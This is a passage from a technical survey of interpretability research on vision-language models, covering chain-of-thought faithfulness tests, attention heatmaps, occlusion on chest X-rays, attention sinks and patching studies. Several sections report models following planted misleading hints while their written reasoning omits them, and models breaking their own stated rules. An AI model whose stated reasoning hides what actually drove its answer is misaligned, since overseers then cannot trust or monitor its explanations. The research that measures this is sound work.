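The driving questions gave a more favourable result, because the dataset marks which camera view holds the evidence. When the models' replies pointed to one set of cameras, it was the marked set 97.3 per cent of the time. Attributions computed from the models' actual answers pointed to the marked set only 86.9 per cent of the time. A model's reply can evidently point to the right evidence even when the model would have given the same answer without that evidence.

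### Following a rule stated in advance

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour before the object counts as that colour. They then showed the models partly coloured line drawings and asked what colour each object was. If a model set its threshold at 50 per cent and an apple was 40 per cent red, the faithful answer was "white". No threshold is objectively correct, so the test distinguishes a model breaking its own rule from a model getting a question wrong. The 20,000 images showed objects in their usual colours, objects in unusual colours (such as a blue strawberry), and plain shapes.

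GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases on objects with strong colour associations. In one case it set a threshold of 50 per cent, stated that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". Nemitz and colleagues also compared objects in their usual colours with shapes that had similar amounts of colour. All five models followed their rules less often for the objects. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5-mini and Opus estimated the coloured area accurately when asked, so misperception is unlikely to explain their violations. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate it, which may account for some of theirs.

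Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people, unlike models, follow their stated rules. Their evidence for the claim about people is weaker. The 173 participants who took the same test stated an average threshold of 60 per cent if asked at the start and 52 per cent if asked at the end, but switched at about 33 and 26 per cent respectively. Near the halfway point, only about 30 per cent of their choices followed the stated rule. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, and point out that more than 80 per cent of choices followed the thresholds inferred from participants' behaviour.

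A threshold inferred from people's choices will fit those choices well, so the second figure is evidence that people were consistent, not that they followed their stated rule. The research Nemitz and colleagues cite puts the overestimate at 10 to 20 per cent, while the gap here was 26 or 27 points. The stronger contrast between people and models is that people treated familiar objects and plain shapes alike, whereas the models' knowledge of an object's usual colour interfered with their rules.

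### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Experimenters can also plant a misleading hint, so that they know one influence a complete explanation should mention. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, used 50 pictures of coloured polygons on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. When they added marks to the image that suggested a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning never mentioned the marks. When they also added a text hint suggesting the same option, the model chose it 49 times, and its reasoning mentioned at least one hint in all but six of those cases.

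The model was wrong more often, but counting only unmentioned hints would make the result look like a large improvement. Most of the new disclosures were also incomplete. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the model's reasoning mentioned the text hint but not the marks.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested whether the content of a chain of thought affects the answer. On 50 recoloured photographs with misleading hints, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got three right when it continued from its own misled reasoning. When they substituted the reasoning it had written without hints, it got 30 right. It got 38 right when given only the answer from the run without hints, and one when given the reasoning from that run with the answer removed. When replacing the reasoning changes the model's answer, the cause may therefore be the answer stated in the new text. With the answer removed, the reasoning was mostly generic,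 so the result does not show that detailed visual reasoning would have been useless.

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short at different points and asked the models for an answer. On mathematical problems with diagrams, models trained for reasoning improved steadily as they received more of their chain. Ordinary instruction-tuned models barely changed, which suggests that they decided early and their reasoning added little.

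A chain of thought that helps a model may still be hard to interpret. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put entire problems inside images and added misleading text hints, such as a note that a professor had indicated option B. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether the answer came mainly from text or from the image. The source was harder to identify for reasoning-trained models, which mentioned the hints more often but worked them into long arguments that looked like analysis of the diagram.

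### Comparing the text with attention and hidden states

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to find the differences in 3,000 pairs of photographs, which differed in an object's colour, position or presence. GLM-4.5V detected that a pair differed in 92.5 per cent of cases, but scored only 58.3 per cent on whether its reasoning matched the actual differences. The second score measures the accuracy of the text, which does not establish what caused the answer.

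Lv and colleagues therefore compared the text with activity inside the models and described two failures. In "perceptual blindness", the model attends little to the region that changed and appears to guess. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly, for instance by giving the wrong colour for an object. Attention is weak evidence of what a model has perceived, so cases given the second label may also be failures of perception.

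They also asked each model, in separate runs, whether a pair was the same and whether it was different, and compared the residual streams. When the answers contradicted each other, the streams diverged more in the later layers, and the MLPs changed their inputs more sharply. These are correlations, but Lv and colleagues also intervened by increasing attention to image tokens, reducing some MLP outputs and favouring words that depended on important image regions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score rose from 29.5 to 33.7 per cent. Because the method changes all three at once, the modest gain does not show which was responsible for the errors.

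### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, present the main evidence in favour of self-explanations. A model reads, for example, a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and the answer, and must guess what the first model will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the predictor's accuracy, the normalised simulatability gain is

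$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, it removes 8 of the 30 points of error, a gain of about 27 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, so Mayne and colleagues also substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in every family, by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge.

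The gain is also an average, and about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved to hit the men.

Mayne and colleagues object to planted-hint tests because capable models increasingly ignore the hints, which leaves nothing to measure. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna still follows hints on some image questions. It followed misleading hints on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, without mentioning any of them, and on none of 48 questions about recoloured photographs.

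The main experiments of Mayne and colleagues used text descriptions and two-way choices, so they don't show that explanations of answers about images are equally informative. Randomness also complicates the measurement. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that answers and explanations can both vary between runs on the same input, and argues against treating a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness alone would limit Qwen3-32B to a gain of 77.8 per cent, but its measured gain was 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

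Even a perfect score would not reveal the model's internal steps. A model could answer the star question by locating the star and then reading the letter there, or by linking every letter to its surrounding shape and then selecting the letter linked to "star". Both methods give the same answers, so the explanation "I found the star and read the letter inside it" would help an observer predict a model using either method equally well.

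## Attention maps tested against what changes the answer

A model's written reasons may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, but attention weights are part of the computation, because every head multiplies the values it copies by them. If a plot of these weights shows the second panel of the star strip in bright red, readers will naturally conclude that the model used that panel to answer. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and January 2024 and found that attention-based techniques were the most common way of explaining multimodal models, and that researchers had no consistent way of evaluating the explanations.

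### From attention weights to a heatmap

In Gemma 3, each attention head gives the final token a weight for each of the 256 image tokens. A raw attention map shows these weights in a 16 × 16 grid enlarged to the size of the picture. Every text token has its own map for each of the 272 heads, so a single question produces thousands of maps, and someone has to choose which to average.

A heatmap can highlight different areas depending on which word it is taken from. In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026), a map taken from the answer to a query about a duck's neck highlighted its wing. Chen, Tan and Shen suspect that earlier words in the answer had influenced the map. They instead took the map from the target's name in the prompt and subtracted the average map of two neighbouring marker tokens, which attend to unrelated areas. On pictures with labelled object parts,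 9.7 per cent of the resulting map for Qwen2-VL-7B fell inside the right part, compared with at most 8.5 per cent for the other methods. This test doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the highlighted area.

A raw map from one layer also ignores the layers below it. By layer 20, each position has absorbed information from many others, so a weight on an image token is no longer simply a weight on the original patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to account for this mixing. It averages the heads in each layer *ℓ* into one matrix *A*, adds the identity matrix *I* to represent what the residual stream carries forward, and multiplies the layers together:

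$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_\ell + I), \qquad R = \tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1} \cdots \tilde A_1$$

Suppose the word "star" attends to a patch with weight 0.5 in layer 1, and the final token attends to "star" with weight 0.6 in layer 2. Rollout halves these weights to 0.25 and 0.30 and multiplies them, so this path adds 0.075 to the patch's score even if the final token never attends to the patch directly. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with importance scores based on removing inputs or on gradients. But rollout scores are never negative, so they cannot distinguish patches that support the answer from patches that count against it.

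Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, weight attention by its gradient, which is how much the score *y* of a chosen answer would change if an attention weight rose slightly:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and the average is over heads. A head that attends strongly to a patch without affecting *y* contributes nothing to the map. The map also depends on the chosen answer, so it can differ between T and K.

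For models in which text and image read from each other through cross-attention layers, Chefer and colleagues maintain four relevance matrices: text to text, image to image, and one in each direction between them. At the start each token is relevant only to itself, so the first two are identity matrices and the other two are all zeros. When tokens of type *s* attend to others of the same type, the updates are

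$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar A R^{sq}$$

where *q* is the other type. Under the second update, a text token that reads another text token also inherits whatever that token had taken from the image. When tokens of type *s* attend to tokens of type *q*, the updates become

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar R^{ss})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{qs}$$

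Here *R̄* is a rescaled matrix in which a token's own content counts as much as everything it has received from other tokens combined. The last update covers, for example, a text token that attends to an image token that had already attended to some text. A model like Gemma 3, with text and image in one sequence, needs only the first update, applied to one large matrix. The heatmap is the image columns of the final token's row.

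Chefer and colleagues tested their maps on 10,000 questions about pictures by removing image tokens. In LXMERT, a model with cross-attention, accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80 per cent of the image tokens, starting with those ranked least relevant. It fell steeply when they started with the most relevant. The rankings were therefore informative on average, though a particular map could still be wrong. Accuracy never reached zero, because the model could answer some questions from the text alone.

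### Why a large weight can make a small contribution

An attention heatmap can misrank image patches because it shows only the attention weights. The head multiplies each weight by that patch's value vector, and these vectors can have very different effects on the answer. Suppose a head gives one patch a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, so the heatmap shows the first as more than twice as important. If the first patch's vector would raise the correct answer's score by 0.1 at full weight and the second's by 2.0, their contributions are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60. The second patch provides about 90 per cent of the total.

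Gradient weighting would correct this map. If the head's output feeds directly into the answer score, the gradients are 0.1 and 2.0, and multiplying them by the attention weights gives the true contributions. In a deep network the correction is only approximate, because later layers respond nonlinearly and a gradient describes the effect of very small changes.

Blocking a patch gives yet another result, because softmax redistributes its weight to the remaining patches. If the head reads only these two patches, blocking the brighter one, which the heatmap marks as most important, raises the other's weight to 1 and triples the head's total support for the correct answer, from 0.67 to 2.0. Blocking the fainter one reduces the total to 0.1.

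### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first debated whether attention explains predictions in text models, mostly LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) with a single attention layer over the words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also took trained models and either shuffled the weights or searched for weights as different as possible that left the prediction almost unchanged. Because very different weights could produce the same prediction, they argued that the original weights cannot be relied on as a faithful explanation.

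Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, without the network that normally computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first set all the attention weights equal. On one set of news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there and the dataset could not settle the question. They then trained models from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. In the third test they used an LSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital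 notes, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights evidently held some information about which words mattered.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter successfully trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending differently. The new weights usually worked poorly when used to guide the simpler network, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes task. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only one. They also accepted that the alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

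The two sides therefore disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, and part of the remaining disagreement was about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that attention combined with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone, which fits the two-patch example. None of these experiments involved images or dozens of attention layers, so they are a reason for caution when using attention to explain vision-language models, but they do not settle how well it explains them.

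### Image tokens that attract attention regardless of the question

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended heavily to the same few patches, mostly in the background, whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Language models similarly attend heavily to some tokens with little meaning, often a start marker or a punctuation mark, which are called attention sinks. In LLaVA, the image sinks and the start marker both had extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream.

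Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to these image tokens, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They also measured how much each image token added to the text tokens' residual streams, using the length of its value vector after weighting and transformation. Like the patch with weight 0.7 in the example above, the sinks added much less than other image tokens despite their large weights.

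Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that some sinks do carry useful information. They traced these sinks to the vision encoder, which typically gives three to five tokens per picture unusually long vectors. In LLaVA-7B, such tokens received about seven times as much attention as ordinary image tokens. When they isolated image tokens from 300 cat pictures and decoded them into words, the encoder's sinks were strongly associated with "cat", and other tokens much less so. Models given only these sinks did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole, but removing the sinks improved performance on questions about local detail.

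Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier work, including Kang and colleagues', may have confused two kinds of sink. But Kang and colleagues identified sinks by entries 1415 and 2533, while the encoder's sinks have their extreme values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263, so both findings could be correct for different tokens. The experiment with sinks alone shows only that they contain enough information for some questions. A model with access to every image token may not rely on them.

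In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on V\*. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. In four of the models, which use ordinary full attention, the keys of these tokens pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink. Removing the component in that direction from the tokens' keys sent the attention back to the text sink and changed accuracy by at most three points. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received over 90 per cent of the attention on the image.

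In the layers where the sinks in these four models were strongest, they received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output, measured by vector length. This supports Kang and colleagues, at least for extreme sinks. The threshold of 100 times may exclude many of the encoder sinks that Luo and colleagues studied.

Gemma 4 was an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to nearby positions. The question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their values are of ordinary size, and the model uses them: applying the same edit to Gemma-4-12B changed about 15 per cent of its answers. A bright patch of background may therefore affect one model's answer but not another's, and the heatmap alone cannot show whether it does.

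### A test on chest X-rays

In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) imagines a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap over the lungs would look reassuring even if the model had relied only on the notes. Attention maps show how the model distributes attention within the image, but not how much the image contributed to the answer.

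Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heatmaps on real X-rays with questions about whether a finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present. Their main model was MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google with the same 16 × 16 grid of image tokens as Gemma 3. They also tested two versions of it fine-tuned to answer reworded questions more consistently, one changed in layers 15 to 19 and the other in every layer. For comparison, they included Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model. As positive controls, they used two conventional X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that does not need attention.

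The first test used 637 images from the PadChest collection on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the finding. If MedGemma's attention tracked the finding, it should overlap more with the true box than with a shifted or randomly placed one. The overlap score was 0.037 for the true box and between 0.042 and 0.052 for the three kinds of control box. The fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

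The second test used 643 images from another collection, CheXlocalize, on which radiologists had outlined the findings more precisely. No vision-language model's heatmap had more than 22 per cent of its total inside the outline, whether it came from raw attention, rollout, gradient-weighted attention or Winsor-CAM. Both classifiers' maps did significantly better than shuffled versions of the same maps on every measure.

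The 22 per cent figure is less damning when compared with DenseNet121, whose heatmap placed only 20.9 per cent inside the outline. The better MedGemma maps also beat shuffled versions. With gradient weighting, the fully fine-tuned model's maps did so on at least one measure for eight of the ten conditions, but rollout maps did no better than chance. The test therefore shows that some heatmaps locate findings poorly, but not that every vision-language model's heatmaps are worse than the classifiers'.

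The third test, called patch occlusion, asks what the answer depends on. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered one patch of the X-ray with a uniform fill, ran the model again and recorded how far the answer's margin over the alternative fell. Repeating this for all 256 patches gives a second map, of what changes the answer. They compared it with the attention map using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. On PadChest the results were as follows:

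| Model | Rank correlation | Attention inside radiologist's box (%) | Occlusion effect inside box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The negative correlations are statistically reliable but small. Reversing a heatmap's colours would not improve it, because the attention a patch receives is almost no guide to whether it affects the answer. More elaborate heatmaps did not help. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted any change in the margin, up or down, MedGemma's correlation was −0.263 for raw attention, −0.257 for rollout and −0.243 for gradient-weighted attention.

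Qwen3-VL's results show that attention to the right region doesn't mean the answer depends on it. About a fifth of its attention fell inside the radiologist's box, more than for any other model in the table, but only 3 per cent of the occlusion effect did. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's examples from CheXlocalize, its attention maps were nearly uniform, and across that collection their brightest point never fell inside the radiologist's outline.

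LLaVA-RAD was the only model whose attention correlated positively with the occlusion effect, but the correlation was slight and the effect was tiny. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time. A positive correlation therefore means little unless the model also uses the image.

The sign of the correlation also depends on the dataset. On 300 questions from a third dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlation was +0.061 for both the base and partly fine-tuned versions of MedGemma, and +0.053 for the fully fine-tuned version. The evidence therefore supports the claim that attention is a poor guide to what affects these models' answers, but not the stronger claim that the models consistently attend to the wrong places.

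Covering part of an image can show whether a model depends on the right region, even when no heatmap is available. CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, doesn't expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared covering the box a radiologist had marked with covering a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the answer's margin by 0.568 more than covering a random region. When they blurred the regions instead, the difference was 0.692.

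### What occlusion can miss

Occlusion comes closer to testing faithfulness than comparison with a radiologist's outline does, but a grey square on an X-ray can look like an abnormality, so the model may react to the square itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills, but none made the correlation positive on PadChest.

Covering one patch at a time also underestimates evidence that is spread out or repeated. An enlarged heart spans many patches, and a model may still recognise it with any one of them hidden. Each patch would then appear unimportant even if the answer depended on them together. A finding smaller than a patch disappears along with its surroundings, so the map cannot locate it precisely.

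The two maps also measure different things. Occlusion changes pixels before they enter the vision encoder, while attention operates on image tokens after the encoder has combined information from across the picture. If Luo and colleagues are right, a token in an empty corner may hold a summary of the whole scene. The last text token could then use that summary even though covering the corner would not change the answer. The attention map would correctly highlight a token the model used, but the token's position would not show which part of the picture mattered. The attention maps in this test also came only from the last text token, so they would miss visual information that reached it through earlier words in the question.

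The comparison also lacks a benchmark for the rank correlation a good heatmap would achieve against patch occlusion. The classifiers passed the localisation tests, but those tests don't provide one. If the occlusion map is noisy, even an excellent heatmap might score well below 1.

### Using attention maps without treating them as explanations

Attention maps can be good for finding regions worth a closer look. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose a crop when a model became uncertain during its reasoning. The crop was a third of the picture's width and height, and the model received it as a second image. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 4.3 points overall. On V\*, crops chosen from Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map missed the target 78 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the map with the sinks removed.

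The cleaned map is useful here if the crop improves the model's next answer, even if the map doesn't explain the first one. Removing the sinks barely changed the model's answers but greatly changed which patch looked most important. In the four full-attention models, the most-attended image token was never on the target before cleaning, but was on it in 16 to 72 per cent of pictures afterwards.

Small attention weights are often more informative than large ones, which only make a contribution possible. If a head gives the second panel a weight of almost zero, it copied almost nothing from there, unless the value vectors were exceptionally large. This can rule out a direct contribution from the panel through that head, but the panel could still affect the answer through other heads or other positions.

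Heatmaps are therefore useful for deciding what to test. If a map of the star strip highlights the second panel, a researcher can use a counterfactual input or attention knockout to test whether that panel affects the answer. Researchers can also select individual heads by patching their outputs instead of relying on their attention maps.

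## Two routes from image to answer, and why experiments disagreed about them

To answer the star question, a model has to move the letter's identity from a few image tokens to the final token. On the direct route, the final token attends to the second panel's image tokens and copies the letter from them. On the text-mediated route, text tokens such as "star" or "letter" attend to the panel first, and the final token copies the letter from those text tokens. Researchers have tried to tell the two routes apart by blocking or replacing whole groups of tokens. In late 2024, three knockout studies came to different conclusions.

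### Three knockout studies

Zhang and colleagues studied cross-modal information flow in LLaVA models using six types of question about photographs, with about 920 questions of each type that most of the models answered correctly. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the final token from attending to the image tokens made almost no difference for most question types, but stopping it from attending to the question's tokens in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent.

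Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability the most, and did so at two depths. In the first few layers the fall averaged about 60 per cent. Blocking around layer 10 caused a second fall, of about 21 per cent for four of the six question types. Zhang and colleagues then ran separate tests, blocking either the patches that showed objects named in the question or the rest of the picture. Blocking the rest of the picture caused most of the first fall, and blocking the named objects caused most of the second. They concluded that the question's tokens first receive general information about the scene, then details of the relevant objects, and pass the result to the final token in the middle layers.

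Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 photographs, and began the model's reply with "It is a" so that the next word would name the object. Replacing about 33 image tokens on and around the object with an average token made 87 per cent of the correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random image tokens changed none. The information identifying the object therefore started in a small part of the picture. They then left those tokens intact and only stopped the final token from attending to them. Accuracy did not change when they did this in the first ten layers, but it fell by 18 per cent when they did it in layers 15 to 24 and by 33 per cent when they did it in every layer.

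So two-thirds of the answers survived. Neo and colleagues had not stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image, so the surviving answers could have used image information passed through those tokens, or image tokens farther from the object. The loss was larger when they blocked every layer, which also shows a weakness of short windows, since a final token cut off in nine or ten layers can read the same information in the others.

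In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that both routes play a role. They had the much larger InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs with and without some of its attention blocked, and used a language model to compare the objects mentioned in the two descriptions. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, but noise in the comparison kept scores at about 0.8 even when almost nothing was blocked. When they stopped the tokens of the description from attending to the image, the score was 0.4. The model could still name the main objects, using image information already stored in the prompt's tokens, but it lost details. In a picture of pigeons around a bagel, for example, it no longer mentioned the bagel or a plastic spoon.

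When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero. They took this as proof that the prompt's tokens hold an essential summary of the picture. But the description's tokens could still attend to every image token, and the model replied that it could not describe images, or repeated "I'm sorry", rather than producing a poor description. It may have behaved as if there were no picture, in which case the zero does not measure how much visual detail normally passes through the prompt.

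### Giving the two routes conflicting information

The three studies used different tasks and blocked different connections, and all of them relied on knockout, which tests whether a model can manage without a connection. Salazar and colleagues set out in 2026 to test which route a model normally uses. They chose three tasks:

- recognition, such as "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
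- spatial relations, such as "Where is the circle in relation to the square?"
- localisation, such as "Where is the circle in the image?"

Each task had a set of 400 drawings of coloured shapes and a set of photographs. The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B.

They divided the input into the image tokens, the question's text tokens and the final token, and applied activation patching and knockout to whole groups at once. Suppose the original drawing shows a circle and the counterfactual shows a star in the same place and colour. After the text tokens are patched at every layer, they carry whatever information the model took from the star, while the image tokens still represent the circle. The answer then shows which group the model relies on.

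| Task | Answers that followed the text tokens, drawings (%) | Answers that followed the text tokens, photographs (%) | Pairs of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0 | 3.3 | 61 |
| Spatial relations | 98.0 | 91.4 | 959 |
| Localisation | 0.0 | 89.9 | 1,770 |

All the other answers followed the image tokens, so recognition used the direct route and spatial relations used the text-mediated one. Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. For spatial relations, patching the image tokens changed the answer only in the earlier layers, patching the text tokens changed it in the middle layers, and patching the final token changed it near the end. For recognition, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer.

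Localisation used a different route for photographs than for drawings. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model may first have to find the one the question names. InternVL3.5-4B and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL behaved like Qwen3-VL-4B, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated route for localisation even on drawings. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that, in LLaVA models, stopping all later tokens from reading the object hurt performance when done in the early to middle layers and hardly mattered after that. These layers are earlier than those in which the final token read the object in Neo and colleagues' work, as one would expect if text tokens collect the location first.

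The prompt mattered too. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers after a recognition question, patching the text tokens in the middle layers began to change the model's answer. Rewording the question without listing answers did not have this effect.

These results could explain much of the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues used open recognition questions, for which Salazar and colleagues found the direct route. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types listed the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and the others asked where an object was or involved more than one object. Salazar and colleagues found text mediation for these kinds of questions. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by rerunning the original questions with patching. The star question is harder to classify because the model has to name a letter but find it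 by its position inside a shape.

### Blocking the route that the model uses

Salazar and colleagues found that blocking the direct route made almost no difference to recognition. We would expect recognition to fail if it uses that route. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they blocked each connection at every layer.

| Task | Pictures | Image to final token blocked | Image to text blocked | Text to final token blocked |
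|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Someone who saw only these figures would probably conclude that the final token never reads the image.

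Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the text tokens alone were enough. They gave the model a picture of random noise and, at every layer, patched in the text tokens from a run on the real picture. For photographs, the model answered 81.9 per cent of recognition questions correctly, 94.9 per cent of those about spatial relations and 95.8 per cent of those about localisation. With a plain black picture instead of noise, recognition accuracy was 91.7 per cent. The text tokens therefore contained the object's identity, even though patching them had almost no effect when the image tokens were intact.

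On drawings, accuracy was 100 per cent for all three tasks, but the restoration score for localisation was only 0.08. Salazar and colleagues calculated accuracy by comparing only the four permitted answers (top, bottom, left and right), and the correct one always ranked highest among them. Without that restriction, the model ranked "center" highest for 399 of the 400 drawings. Even with the real drawing, it ranked "center" highest 184 times. The text tokens held enough information to choose between the four directions, but the model would seldom have answered with the correct one.

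Salazar and colleagues conclude that the text-mediated route serves as a backup when the direct route fails. They compare this with self-repair in text-only language models, where other components partly make up for one that researchers remove. In the studies they cite, performance still dropped after the removal, whereas in their own experiments it barely changed.

### A toy model with a backup

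A very small model can reproduce these results. Suppose it only has to choose between T and K. The direct route supplies a signal *d*, which is +1 for T, −1 for K and 0 if nothing arrives, and the text-mediated route supplies a signal *t* in the same way. The final token gives the direct route three times as much weight:

$$s = 6d + 2t, \qquad P(\mathrm{T}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here *s* is the logit difference between T and K. The original picture contains a T and the counterfactual a K.

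| Intervention | *d* | *t* | *s* | *P*(T) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 8 | 0.9997 | T |
| Block the direct route | 0 | +1 | 2 | 0.88 | T |
| Block the text-mediated route | +1 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 | T |
| Patch the text tokens from the K picture | +1 | −1 | 4 | 0.98 | T |
| Patch the image tokens from the K picture, after the text has read the original | −1 | +1 | −4 | 0.02 | K |
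| Use a noise picture, with text tokens from the T picture | 0 | +1 | 2 | 0.88 | T |

Blocking tests whether a route is necessary. Neither route is, since the model still answers T when either one is blocked. Patching from a matched picture tests which route the model uses. The restoration score is 0.98 for the image tokens and 0.02 for the text tokens, so the model uses the direct route. Patching into noise tests whether a route is sufficient, and the text-mediated route is enough to produce the right answer. All three results are correct, but only the test of use identifies the route that normally determines the answer.

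The toy model also shows that a backup can work without any rerouting. The final token always adds both signals in the same way, so when the stronger one is removed, the weaker one determines the answer. A second model that ignores *t* unless *d* is missing would give the same answer as the first in every row of the table. But patching the text tokens would lower the logit difference from 8 to 4 in the first model and leave it at 6 in the second. Accuracy would not reveal this difference, and neither would a restoration score based on probabilities close to 0 or 1. Salazar and colleagues' results show that a usable backup exists, but not whether Qwen3-VL switches to it or adds it in all the time.

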